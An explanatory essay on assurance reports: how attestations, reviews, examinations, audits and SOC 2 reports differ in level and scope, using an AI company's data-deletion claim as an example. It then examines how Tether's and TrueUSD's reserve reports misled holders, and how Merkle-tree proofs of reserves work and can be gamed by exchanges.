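# Attestation, audit and proof of reserves, and what assurance can support about AI systems

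## What an assurance report is and how its strength is measured

An assurance report is an independent party's written conclusion about someone else's claim. The most familiar example is the auditor's report in a company's annual accounts. The managers claim that the accounts give a fair picture, and an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on whether they do. Accountants write similar reports on greenhouse gas figures, compliance with laws and the controls inside computer systems. Crypto exchanges and issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar) publish reports on the assets behind their customers' money. Accountants write some of these reports. Others, called "proof of reserves", often rely on cryptographic checks that customers can run themselves.

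AI companies now also commission outside checks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe tests of particular model capabilities by specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and security certifications such as SOC 2. They found little evidence that outside assurance covers how these companies govern themselves.

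The value of any of these documents depends on how sure the assessor is (the *level* of assurance) and on which company, system, claim and dates the work covered (its *scope*). Accountants have well-developed terms for describing both. As an example, suppose an AI company states that it deletes every customer's prompts within 30 days.

### The parties, the claim and the criteria

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules that accountants in many countries follow. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on everything except historical financial information, so it is the natural starting point for AI. The standard requires at least three parties in every engagement. The "responsible party" answers for the thing under examination, which here means the company that makes the claim. The "practitioner" is the assessor. The "intended users" are the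 readers who will use the report to make decisions. The company can hire the assessor, and often does, but the assessor cannot be an intended user and the company cannot be the only one.

The assessor must know the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion, and keeps that responsibility even when hiring a specialist, such as a machine-learning engineer. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

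An assessor also needs a yardstick, which accountants call the criteria. In IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months, and the two could get different answers about the same customers. An assessor can conclude only that the company applied its stated criteria properly. The criteria therefore have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers must be able to see them. For the deletion claim, someone has to settle whether "deletes" includes backups and whether "prompts" includes uploaded files.

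Criteria that are unsuitable for a high level of assurance are also unsuitable for a low one, so a less demanding engagement can't make up for a vague claim. *AT Section 101* sets the same rule in the United States. It is an older text from the accountants' own institute, the AICPA, and is still kept by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The rule is a problem for anyone who wants at least some assurance that "the model is safe", because there are no agreed criteria for judging that claim.

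### The ladder of engagements

**Agreed-upon procedures.** At the lowest level, the company and the assessor agree on a list of steps. For the deletion claim, the only step might be to search the main database on 15 March for fifty prompts that customers sent in January. The assessor might then report that forty-nine were gone and one was still there, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions.

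Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the assessor gives no opinion and does not claim that the steps were the right ones. The report must also include a warning that additional steps might have revealed other matters. A second assessor who did the same work should get equivalent results, which is why the IAASB accepts verbs like "compare", "trace" and "recalculate" but warns against "we certify" and "we verify", and why readers have reason to be suspicious of a report of this kind that says "we verify".

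An assessor must still turn the work down if they know that the steps are inappropriate for their purpose, perhaps because the company chose them to sway readers. But the international ethics code for accountants has no independence requirements for this kind of engagement, so the report must disclose whether any applied. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AT Section 201* restricts use of the report to the parties who agreed to the steps, so it is not intended for outsiders who find it on a website.

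In a **review**, or limited assurance engagement, the assessor chooses the work and reaches a conclusion. The assessor mostly questions staff and performs "analytical procedures", which means comparing figures to see whether they make sense together. For the deletion claim, the assessor might interview the engineers and check whether storage grows more slowly than traffic. If something looks wrong, the assessor must investigate until the matter is resolved. Questions alone are not enough, as AICPA staff explain in Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026).

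A limited-assurance conclusion is worded as a double negative. In the international wording, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company's statement is not fairly stated. Accountants call this negative assurance. How much comfort it gives depends on how much work the assessor did, which varies a great deal. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above a "clearly more than inconsequential" increase in the reader's confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two reports with identical conclusions can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. Readers need the summary of procedures to see the difference, which is why the IAASB expects more detail there than in a reasonable-assurance report.

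The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets auditing standards for government work, has raised the same concern. In June 2026 it objected to a draft American rule that would add extra procedures to reviews of sustainability reports, warning that readers might believe those reviews gave more assurance than other reviews. GAO also cautions in *Chapter 7*, on attestation work, that neither a review nor agreed-upon procedures involves enough work to develop the kind of findings and recommendations that government audits often contain.

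"**Examination**" is the American term for what international standards call a "**reasonable assurance engagement**". The assessor works out how the claim could be false and then looks for evidence that it is. This includes learning how the company's controls work, checking that they exist and, if the conclusion depends on them, testing whether they operate. Under PCAOB standards, evidence from outside sources is generally more reliable than the company's own records, and what the assessor observes directly is more reliable than what someone reports. For the deletion claim, the assessor would draw a fresh sample, search the backups, watch the deletion job run and try to recover something it had supposedly removed.

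The assessor states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion" the statement is fairly stated "in all material respects". An error is material if it would influence a reasonable person. Even a positive conclusion is well short of a guarantee. The IAASB points out that assessors test samples, controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

A financial audit gives the same reasonable assurance about financial statements, usually a complete set. In a sample opinion from the accounting firm BerryDunn, the statements "present fairly, in all material respects, the financial position" of the company, along with its results and cash flows.

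People often call a report "clean" when its conclusion is unmodified. In a *qualified* conclusion, the assessor accepts the claim except for a stated problem. In an *adverse* conclusion, the assessor rejects the claim. A *disclaimer* means that the assessor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company that publicises the report without mentioning the disclaimer tells its readers almost nothing.

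### Why an attestation can be as strong as an audit

An attestation can provide as much assurance as an audit, although many people believe it is weaker by definition. In a letter to the PCAOB, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022), a body affiliated with the AICPA, wrote that an assessor obtains the same level of assurance in an examination as in a financial statement audit. The AICPA staff writing in the Journal of Accountancy agree, and they built their 2026 draft rules on that equivalence.

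The American attestation standards cover examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures, so "an attestation" can provide high assurance, moderate assurance or none. An examination usually differs from an audit in scope.

| Engagement | Level of assurance | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | None | The listed steps and nothing else |
| Review | Limited (American standards also have "moderate") | Any claim with suitable criteria |
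| Examination | Reasonable (or "high") | Any claim with suitable criteria |
| Financial audit | Reasonable | Usually a complete set of financial statements |

An assessor who examined the deletion claim could become as sure about deletion as an auditor is about the accounts, but would learn nothing about whether the company can pay its debts or whether its model helps people write malware. An audit of the accounts would give no information about deletion or malware either.

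The accountants' own wording blurs the distinction between scope and level. Under the PCAOB text, a review report must state that a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination", but "scope" there means the amount of work, which is a matter of level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. These also combine the two, rising with both confidence and breadth, so a reader given a single grade still has to ask about each.

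### What people mean by "attestation"

Even among accountants, "attestation" has two uses. In the American standards, it is a general term covering several types of engagement. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes the rules as a common foundation, a section for each type of engagement, and extra sections for particular subjects. (The proposed revisions would apply from June 2029.) In the international standards, an "attestation engagement" is one where somebody other than the assessor does the measuring. If the assessor does it, the engagement is "direct". An assessor who checks a company's own test results for a model is doing something like an attestation engagement. A laboratory that runs its own tests and reports the scores is doing something closer to a direct engagement, though it may not have followed any assurance standard.

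Crypto companies and the press use "attestation" loosely for almost any outside report on reserves. In *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution*, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warn that such reports, whatever they are called, are not equivalent to financial statement audits and often provide no assurance on the information in them. The staff were describing services that may follow no particular requirements, and some of the providers are not accounting firms, so the warning does not show that attestation engagements are weak in general.

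Sometimes a company "attests" to something itself. For example, an executive signs a statement that the company deletes prompts within 30 days, and nobody independent checks it. Accountants call this statement an *assertion*, and they call the assurances that managers give an assessor during the work *representations*. Both count as evidence, but they come from the party with the most to gain. A report that relies heavily on representations mostly repeats what the company said.

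Engineers use "attestation" in another sense, for a signed or cryptographic proof that particular software ran on particular hardware, or that a particular model produced an output. No human gives an opinion. Such a proof might establish that the approved deletion program ran last night without showing whether the program also deletes data from the backups.

### One date or a whole period

Scope includes time, and many readers miss the difference between a date and a period. Financial statements cover both. In the BerryDunn wording, the financial position is "as of December 31", while the results and cash flows are for the years then ended. If a company borrowed money on 30 December and repaid it on 2 January, its year-end cash balance would be accurate but misleading about how much cash it usually holds.

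SOC 2, the security report that many technology companies show to customers, comes in two versions that differ on this point. It is an AICPA examination of a service provider's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the assessor gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably, as of one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and their results. The international standard ISAE 3402 has the same two types for controls that affect customers' financial reporting, and its American counterpart is AT-C section 320.

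Both types give reasonable assurance. A Type 1 report on the deletion claim would support the conclusion that on 31 March the company had a deletion job that would remove prompts on time if it ran properly. Only a Type 2 report would cover whether the job ran properly over a period, such as April to September. The phrase "SOC 2 compliant" on a website leaves out which type of report the company has, what period it covers and whether the assessor found exceptions.

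Neither type covers the future. IAASB suggests that assessors may need to state this, since controls that worked last year can become inadequate when conditions change. Under the PCAOB text, assessors have no responsibility to stay informed of events after the date of the report. This matters more for AI than for accounts because companies constantly change models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

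### What a clean report should do to belief

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious problem at 20% before seeing the report, and the assessor never raises a false alarm. How much a clean report should change that estimate then depends on the detection rate, which is how often the check would find a serious problem if there were one.

Among 1,000 hypothetical companies in this position, 200 have the problem and 800 do not. A check with a 40% detection rate catches 80 of the 200 and misses 120. All 800 sound companies also get clean reports, so 120 of the 920 clean reports, or 13%, belong to companies with the problem. A check with a 90% detection rate misses only 20, so the share falls to 20 out of 820, or 2.4%.

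Write *p* for the chance of a problem beforehand and *d* for the detection rate. Then:

**chance of a problem after a clean report = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

This is Bayes' rule for the case with no false alarms. If assessors mistakenly flag 10% of sound companies, the chance that a company with a clean report is unsound rises from 13% to about 14%.

The IAASB distinguishes the risk that an error arises and gets past the company's own controls, which corresponds roughly to *p*, from "detection risk", the risk that the assessor's procedures miss it, which corresponds roughly to 1 − *d*. But no standard assigns numbers to the levels of assurance, and the IAASB describes the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", so readers should not equate 40% with limited assurance or 90% with reasonable assurance. They have to estimate *d* themselves from the description of the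 work.

They also have to estimate it for the problem they care about, and that estimate depends on scope. Suppose half of the 200 troubled companies have their problem in an area the assessor never looked at. A check that finds 90% of the problems within its scope then catches 90 companies and misses 110. The chance of a problem after a clean report is 110 out of 910, or 12%, which is barely better than with the 40% check that covered everything. If a company knows where its problem is and can keep that area out of scope, *d* drops to zero and a clean report should leave the reader's estimate at 20%.

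## Reserve attestations and how stablecoin issuers' reports misled

A stablecoin issuer takes in dollars, issues tokens and promises to buy them back at a dollar each. Anyone can count the tokens, because public blockchains record them, but only the issuer and its banks can see the money. Holders therefore depend on someone independent to check the reserves. Tether, the largest issuer, has hired a succession of outside firms to report on its reserves since 2017. Their reports differ widely in how much assurance they provide, and the weakest came when Tether's finances were in the worst shape.

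### How an accountant checks the reserves

The issuer writes a reserve statement, and the accountant reports on it. In Tether's statement for 30 September 2023, the managers asserted that at 11:59 pm UTC the group had at least $86.4 billion in assets and $83.2 billion in liabilities, almost all owed to token holders. That left a surplus of $3.2 billion. The managers also set out the accounting policies behind the figures, and the accountant used those policies as the criteria for evaluating them.

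BDO Italia's *Independent Auditors' Report on the Consolidated Reserves Report* (2023) lists the steps the firm took in examining Tether's reserves report. The firm got confirmation letters directly from banks and depositaries, which matters because a company could alter a statement it passes on itself. For the gold, it carried out inventory procedures and used a specialist's tests on a sample. It checked the valuation of a "significant sample" of assets. For a sample of the loans Tether had made, it read the contracts and traced the transactions to see whether the collateral existed.

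A stablecoin issuer's liabilities exclude some of the tokens it has created. Tether had issued tokens with a redemption value of $83,217,180,367. It deducted $63,816,704 for tokens that its own companies held, which left $83,153,363,663 owed to outsiders. It also excluded tokens in its "treasury wallet", which it had authorised but not yet issued. An issuer could understate its liabilities by claiming customers' tokens as its own, so an assessor needs to know who controls the wallets. BDO Italia checked Tether's reconciliation of its ledger against the blockchains.

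BDO Italia worked under ISAE 3000 (Revised) and gave reasonable assurance, with a positive opinion that Tether had fairly presented the statement in all material respects. Many descriptions of these reports get this wrong. For example, the news site Sandmark's *KPMG Audited a Tether Entity That Was Not Every Holder's Counterparty* (2026) describes an attestation as a report on management's figures without the testing or opinion of a full audit. BDO Italia's report included both testing and an opinion, and was limited mostly in scope.

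The report was most limited in the time it covered. BDO Italia signed it on 31 October, a month after the reporting date, but wrote that it had not considered activity before or after the reporting date when testing the balances. It studied the group's internal controls to plan its work, but gave no opinion on whether they worked.

It also gave no assurance on the managers' judgement that the group could stay in business. The valuations assumed normal trading conditions, with no major custodian or counterparty in serious trouble. That is a large assumption, because the token's holders are most likely to want their dollars back in a panic.

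The quality of the assets also mattered, because Tether had $5.2 billion out in secured loans and losing 62% of that would have wiped out its surplus. The statement named no borrowers and listed no dealings with related companies. BDO Italia's opinion was that Tether had applied its own policies properly, but that did not establish whether loans, gold and bitcoin are sensible backing for a promise to pay dollars on demand. The rating agency S&P Global pointed out in 2024 that Tether had no public rules on which assets could go into the reserves.

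Whether an auditor's assurance covers a statement can depend on where it appears in the report. Tether's statement that assets of equal value back all its tokens appeared in the notes, under a heading stating that the auditor provided no assurance on them. The assured part of the report did include the claim that total assets exceeded total liabilities, so the difference was small in this case, but a reader who quoted the statement about backing would have been relying on Tether's word alone.

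### Tether's cash on 15 September 2017

Tether's early checks were much weaker. In March 2017 the American bank Wells Fargo stopped clearing payments for Tether and for Bitfinex, a crypto exchange with the same owners and managers. ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*, an account of the New York Attorney General's 2021 settlement with both companies, reports that Tether then had no formal banking relationship for six months. Tether's general counsel held up to $61.5 million for it in a trust account, and another $382 million was in an account belonging to Bitfinex.

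By mid-September at least 442 million tethers were in circulation, so the trust account held no more than 14 cents for each. At the time, Tether promised on its website that traditional currency in its reserves backed every token one-to-one.

As rumours spread, Tether hired the New York accounting firm Friedman LLP to check its cash as of 15 September 2017. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which brought its own case in October 2021, found that Tether had picked the date and that its principals knew it in advance. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, Tether International opened a bank account on 15 September, and Bitfinex moved $382,064,782 into it the same day. Friedman's figures were for 8 pm, and the New York Attorney General concluded that nobody reading them would have understood that the cash had arrived that morning.

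Friedman LLP's *Memorandum Regarding Consulting Services Performed* (2017) describes a consulting job, a type of engagement that ranks below even agreed-upon procedures. The CFTC calls the work a "review", but it was not a review in the accountants' sense. Friedman wrote that its procedures were "not for the purpose of providing assurance", that only Tether's management should use the memo, and that it had not examined the terms of the bank accounts. It matched the token count to a public website without testing the website. Tether nonetheless published the result as a verification of its reserves.

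Friedman's memo was fairly candid, and the fault lay mainly in how Tether used it. The figures may also have been correct. The CFTC describes the $382 million as reserve funds that Bitfinex had been holding, and does not describe the money going back afterwards, so this was different from borrowing an unrelated party's cash overnight. But readers wanted to know whether Tether routinely kept the dollars in its own accounts, and a balance at 8 pm on a date Tether chose could not show that.

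### The bank letter of November 2018

Bitfinex relied on Crypto Capital, a payment processor registered in Panama. By July 2018 the processor held more than $1 billion for Bitfinex and Tether, and their shared finance chief said this was over 80% of their money. Bitfinex then found that it could not withdraw its funds. Its contact at Crypto Capital said authorities in Poland and Portugal had frozen more than $500 million.

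Tether helped cover Bitfinex's shortfall. According to ACAMS, it sent Bitfinex $400 million in August and September 2018, which Bitfinex repaid by redeeming 400 million tethers. In October, Tether announced that a firm had confirmed its reserves after "a random date balance inspection". The firm was a law firm, not an accounting firm. The CFTC found that it had compared two bank accounts with the tokens in circulation on 1 June, using information that Tether supplied or that was public on the blockchain. Because the check covered only 1 June, it could not reflect the transfers to Bitfinex that began in August.

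On 1 November 2018, Deltec Bank in the Bahamas wrote a letter putting Tether's balance at $1.8 billion, enough to cover the tokens then in circulation. The journalist Amy Castor notes in *NYAG/Tether, Bitfinex settlement reveals commingling of funds, years of shenanigans* that the signature was illegible and had no name under it. The next day, Tether began moving hundreds of millions of dollars from its account at Deltec to Bitfinex's account there.

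The regulators' accounts differ on how much Tether transferred to Bitfinex. The CFTC gives $625 million for November, about a third of the balance in the letter. ACAMS, drawing on the New York settlement, counts five transfers worth $475 million. In exchange, Bitfinex told Crypto Capital to credit Tether in its ledger. Tether had therefore exchanged money in a bank for a claim on Crypto Capital, a processor whose funds, the CFTC found, were "at least encumbered, but more likely wholly unavailable". Tether and Bitfinex did not finalise a written loan agreement until March 2019. Tether says that Bitfinex's parent company repaid the loan in full by January 2021.

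The bank may well have stated the balance correctly. A bank that confirms a balance does not promise that the customer will leave the money there, and it may not know about the customer's arrangements with an affiliate.

### How often Tether had the dollars

The CFTC found that Tether's bank accounts contained enough currency to back the tokens in circulation on only 218 of the 791 days (27.6%) between 2 September 2016 and 1 November 2018. This count includes accounts that others held in trust for Tether.

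This figure is a share of days. It doesn't show how large the shortfall was on a bad day, so it doesn't mean that Tether had only 27.6 cents for each dollar, as people sometimes think. It also leaves out money in other people's accounts, which Tether emphasized in its reply. FinTech Futures' *CFTC hits Tether with $41m fine for ‘misleading’ stablecoin claims* quotes Tether as saying the CFTC had found "simply that reserves were not all in cash" and not all in an account in Tether's name at all times. Tether also told the CFTC that it had never failed to honour a redemption.

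The reply is partly fair, since the 573 days do not prove that Tether's total assets fell short. But Tether had promised to hold currency in its own reserves, and the assets it relied on instead were poor substitutes. The CFTC found that Tether and Bitfinex had kept assets with third parties under at least 51 arrangements, only 22 of which had a formal contract. At times Tether counted as reserves money that it only expected to receive. The New York Attorney General went further than the CFTC and found that, for periods from mid-2017, Tether held no reserves backing its tokens one-to-one.

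Tether and Bitfinex paid New York $18.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Tether paid the CFTC $41 million without admitting or denying the agency's findings. New York also required quarterly reports on the make-up of the reserves for two years. According to Sandmark, Tether's current quarterly attestations come from that requirement.

### TrueUSD

An issuer can mislead by timing cash transfers around a reporting date, or by keeping its reserves for years in assets other than cash.

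In September 2024 the SEC charged TrueCoin and TrustToken with defrauding investors in the stablecoin TrueUSD, which the companies had advertised as fully backed by US dollars or their equivalent. According to the SEC, more than half a billion dollars of the reserves was in a speculative offshore fund by March 2022. The SEC alleged that the companies knew by the autumn of 2022 that the fund was having trouble paying redemptions, but kept describing the token as backed one-for-one. By September 2024, according to the SEC, 99% of the reserves were in the fund. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

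Attestations on TrueUSD's reserves continued to appear while the money sat in the fund. More frequent reports would not have helped much, because the problem was the criteria. If the issuer's policies count a fund holding as a reserve at face value, an accountant can confirm every day that the holding exists and that the total matches the token count, without ever learning whether anyone could turn the holding into dollars.

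### KPMG's opinion on Tether in 2026

For years Tether said it could not get a full audit because the large accounting firms feared for their reputations. On 13 August 2026 it announced that it had one, in which KPMG US gave an unqualified opinion on the 2025 financial statements of Tether International, S.A. de C.V., the company in El Salvador that issues USDT.

KPMG confirmed its audit of Tether by email to the press. As quoted in Investing.com's *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026), the firm named the entity, the year, the type of opinion and the AICPA standards it had followed, then declined to comment further because of client confidentiality. Tether says the audit covered the full balance sheet, income statement, changes in equity and cash flows under US accounting rules, and that reserves exceeded liabilities by $6.8 billion on 31 December 2025.

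This is an advance in scope, especially because the notes to the accounts would ordinarily disclose related-party dealings and lawsuits. AICPA standards are normal for private American companies, so using them is not a defect.

But Tether published neither the opinion nor the statements. Roberts (2026), in the Fortune column *Tether has the gold*, still wrote that the audit "should finally put to rest" the theory that USDT lacked proper backing.

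KPMG has said that it examined Tether's accounts for 2025 and accepted them, and a reader can reasonably conclude that it did, since KPMG is very unlikely to be wrong about this. That makes it less likely that Tether had a very large shortfall at the end of that year. The $6.8 billion figure is slightly less certain because only Tether has stated it publicly, though it would be reckless for a company to misquote an audited figure while its auditor was watching.

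An unqualified audit opinion can still come with paragraphs drawing attention to other matters. BDO Italia's unmodified opinion in 2023 came with several, including some on three lawsuits and the limits of the valuations. Without KPMG's report, outsiders cannot see whether it has similar paragraphs, who had borrowed from Tether, or what the accounts disclose about a New York class action in which the audited company is a defendant.

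It also matters which company is audited. The audit covers Tether International but not its parent or sister companies. Sandmark found that Tether International became the contractual counterparty of some USDT holders only on 27 January 2025, when it took over their contracts from another group company, Tether Limited. It had always been the counterparty of the other holders, under an earlier name. Tether hasn't said how many holders are in each group.

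Tether had earlier announced a surplus of $6.3 billion for the same date, based on BDO's quarterly report. The audited figure is half a billion dollars higher. There could be an innocent explanation, such as different accounting rules or late adjustments, and a reader with the notes to both sets of figures could probably find it quickly.

The audited figure is also out of date. In BDO's quarterly reports, the surplus fell from $8.23 billion on 31 March 2026, as Tether (2026) announced, to $4.11 billion on 30 June. By 30 September it was back up to $7.95 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Tether Reports $1.5B Q3 Profit as Excess USDT Reserves Near $8B* (2026). Swings of this size are unsurprising given what Tether owns. A Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026), lists $19.1 billion of gold and $8.4 billion of bitcoin in the September reserves. A 29% fall in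 the price of both would eliminate the surplus.

At the price used in the September report, $8.4 billion is about 100,000 bitcoin. Within days, Tether's chief executive said that the company held 150,000 (Daodu, 2026, *Tether Says It Holds 150,000 Bitcoin*). Both numbers could be true. BDO's recent reports cover Tether International, whereas the 2023 report covered the holding company and its subsidiaries, so the other 50,000 might belong to a different part of the group. Tether might also have bought some after 30 September. Either way, USDT holders have no assurance that the other 50,000 exist or back the token.

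### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, will soon make some of this reporting compulsory in the United States. Licensed issuers will have to publish the number of tokens outstanding and the amount and composition of their reserves every month. A registered public accounting firm must examine each month-end report. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report to their regulator, and they face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false one. If "examine" has its usual meaning in American accounting, the monthly reports will come with reasonable assurance.

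An issuer with more than $50 billion of tokens outstanding must also publish audited annual accounts, unless it already reports to the SEC as a public company. The accounts must disclose related-party transactions, and the auditor must follow PCAOB standards. The Act takes effect 120 days after federal regulators issue final rules or on 18 January 2027, whichever comes first.

USDT has a foreign issuer and is not a licensed US stablecoin. The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* reports that KPMG did not use the PCAOB standards that the Act prescribes. Tether has launched a separate token, USAT, to meet the American rules. Anchorage Digital Bank issues USAT, and Deloitte examined the token's first reserve report. According to Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Issuer Tether Uses Deloitte for USAT Reserve Report* (2026), $17.6 million of assets backed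 17.5 million tokens, making USAT about one ten-thousandth the size of USDT.

The Act would have addressed the TrueUSD case directly, because it limits reserves to cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasuries and a few similar assets. That excludes speculative funds, gold, bitcoin and corporate loans. The Act does less about timing, because issuers will know all twelve reporting dates in advance and most issuers are far too small for the annual audit requirement to apply.

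### Checks that would have exposed each case

A few weeks of bank statements would have been enough to expose the problem in September 2017, because they would have shown an account that opened on the reporting date and received $382 million the same day, which is hard to explain. Friedman could also have chosen a date that had already passed, so that no one could add money for the review. By the CFTC's count, a day drawn at random from its 26-month period had a 72% chance of showing too little money in Tether's own accounts. Two days drawn independently had a 92% chance of including at least one such day. The chance of finding a shortfall can fall to zero if the company picks the date and prepares for it.

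To detect the November 2018 transfers, an assessor would have needed account statements from after the attested date. An assessor who waited two weeks before signing would have seen the money leave for Bitfinex, and would then have needed to ask Crypto Capital in writing to confirm the balance Tether had received in return and whether Tether could withdraw it. The CFTC found that Tether itself lacked some of the processor's account statements and relied on an internal ledger of what it believed the processor held. BDO Italia's 2023 procedures were a clear improvement because they included direct confirmations, but their stated scope would still have excluded a transfer made the following day.

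TrueUSD's assessor needed to check what the money in the account had bought, by asking the custodian for a list of the assets, their legal owner and the terms for withdrawing cash. Better still, the issuer could have redeemed a large sum while the assessor watched. By the autumn of 2022 the fund was already struggling to pay, so requesting $50 million then or later would probably have been more informative than another year of daily attestations.

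Outsiders cannot run any of these tests on Tether's 2025 accounts, but they can check whether the audited company is the one named in their own terms of service. They can also ask Tether for the audit opinion, financial statements and notes. KPMG cited client confidentiality, which the client is free to waive.

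## How proof of reserves works and what it omits

Customers of crypto exchanges can check more for themselves than stablecoin holders can. The coins an exchange holds for them are on public blockchains, so it can prove some facts about those coins directly to anyone. In a *proof of reserves*, the exchange tries to show that it controls a certain number of coins and that it owes its customers no more than that number. Engineers often call these two demonstrations together a "proof of solvency", although a company can pass it and still be insolvent.

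### Proving control of the coins

Each coin on a blockchain is held at an address, and anyone with that address's secret key can spend it. An exchange can therefore prove that it controls the coins at an address by signing a message with the key. The assessor chooses a new message, such as the date and a random phrase, so that the exchange cannot reuse an old signature. Or the assessor can tell the exchange to move a specific amount at a specific time, then check the blockchain for the transfer.

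Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, moved more than 420,000 bitcoin in a single transaction in 2011 to reassure sceptical customers. The transfer showed that it could spend the coins that day, but not how many it owed. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) reports that the transfer also exposed the size of the exchange's business and the addresses it controlled, and that Mt. Gox never repeated it. The exchange later collapsed after losing more than $450 million of customers' assets.

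### Proving what the exchange owes

The simplest way to prove what an exchange owes is to publish a list of every customer's balance. Each customer can check their own entry, and anyone can add up the total. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin started from this idea in a 2022 post that ChainCatcher translated. The list compromises customers' privacy, because outsiders can see the balances and how they change even if the exchange disguises the names.

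A *Merkle sum tree* reveals much less. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. If the data changes, so does the fingerprint, and no one can feasibly find two sets of data with the same fingerprint.

Suppose an exchange has four customers: Ana with 5 coins, Ben with 3, Chloe with 8 and Dev with 4. The exchange makes a record for each customer, containing the balance and a single hash computed from the balance, the customer's ID and a random number. It then joins each pair of records into a new one, which contains the sum of their balances and a hash that covers both records. The exchange keeps joining records until only one, the root, is left.

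| Level | Records |
|---|---|
| Root | 20 |
| Branches | 8 (Ana and Ben), 12 (Chloe and Dev) |
| Customers | Ana 5, Ben 3, Chloe 8, Dev 4 |

The exchange publishes the root. To check it, Chloe needs her random number, Dev's record (without his name) and the record for Ana and Ben's branch. She adds her 8 coins to Dev's 4 to get 12, then adds the 8 from Ana and Ben's branch to get 20, computing the hashes as she goes. If her result matches the published root, the total includes her 8 coins. With a million customers, she would need only about 20 records from other parts of the tree.

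Now suppose the exchange has only 12 coins. If it leaves Chloe out, the root falls to 12 and matches the coins. Ana, Ben and Dev can all check their balances and find nothing wrong, so the fraud goes undetected unless Chloe checks hers.

The exchange could instead keep Chloe in the tree and invent a fifth customer with a balance of −8. If it pairs this customer with Chloe, their branch adds up to zero and the root is again 12. Only Chloe receives a record containing a negative number. If her software rejects negative balances, she will catch the fraud, and the exchange has gained nothing over leaving her out. If the software accepts them, all four customers' checks will pass.

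### The chance that someone notices

If the exchange omits *k* accounts and each customer independently checks with probability *p*, then:

**chance that someone notices = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If an exchange omits 50 accounts and each customer has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that at least one omitted customer checks is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. It rises to about 50% with 69 omitted accounts and over 99% with 500. The formula does not include account size, so a dishonest exchange would rather omit a few large accounts than many small ones, though customers with large balances probably check more often.

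The true rate of checking may be far below 1%. Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, assume that only 0.01% to 0.1% of customers check an ordinary Merkle proof, because doing so usually means running cryptographic scripts. They did not measure the rate. If it is 0.01%, an exchange that omits 50 accounts has a 0.5% chance of getting caught, and one that omits 5,000 has a chance of about 39%.

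The formula also assumes that the exchange cannot tell who will check. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) explains that it often can, because customers usually start the check on the exchange's own website, so the exchange knows who has checked before. The exchange may also be able to dismiss a few complaints, because some customers will misread the snapshot or forget a recent trade. As Dagher and colleagues point out, a customer whose balance really is missing has no cryptographic evidence of it.

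Jump Crypto modelled both problems, assuming that 1% of customers check overall. It then calculated how many accounts an exchange could rob with a 90% chance of getting away with it:

| | One complaint exposes the fraud | It takes 50 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange cannot predict who checks | 10 accounts | 4,122 accounts |
| Exchange predicts almost perfectly | 1,054 accounts | 411,795 accounts |

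Jump Crypto doesn't claim the worst case is realistic, but an exchange that wants its proof believed should publish the root before anyone asks for a proof, let customers check it where the exchange cannot watch them, and have an independent party handle complaints. Jump Crypto also suggests undercover auditors who open ordinary accounts. Even a few would help, because they would know their own balances and others would be more likely to believe them.

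### From Maxwell's tree to zero-knowledge proofs

CITP's *Provisions*, a blog post introducing Dagher and colleagues' paper, credits the tree to Greg Maxwell, who proposed it in 2013. The tree removed the need to trust an accountant to add up the balances. But it revealed the exchange's total liabilities and let customers learn something about each other's balances. In the post's example, Chloe finds out that somebody has exactly 4 coins.

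Maxwell's version, as Dagher and colleagues describe it, also had a flaw. The hash in each joint record covered the sum of the two balances but not each balance separately. An exchange could therefore tell Ana that her neighbour had 0 coins, tell Ben that his neighbour had 2, and give both of them a total of 5. By doing this again further up the tree, it could publish a root total of 8 instead of 20, and all four customers' checks would pass. Hashing the two balances separately, as in the example above, fixes this.

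*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) found that several high-profile exchanges had implemented their proofs incorrectly, which defeated the proofs' purpose. One mistake was shortening the hashes so much that forging a match became feasible.

Dagher and colleagues designed Provisions mainly to fix the privacy problems. The exchange publishes a *commitment* to each balance, which fixes the number without revealing it. For a balance *b* and a random number *r*, the commitment is g^b × h^r, where g and h are public values. Multiplying two commitments adds their balances, so anyone can multiply the four in the example to get a commitment to 20 without learning any balance.

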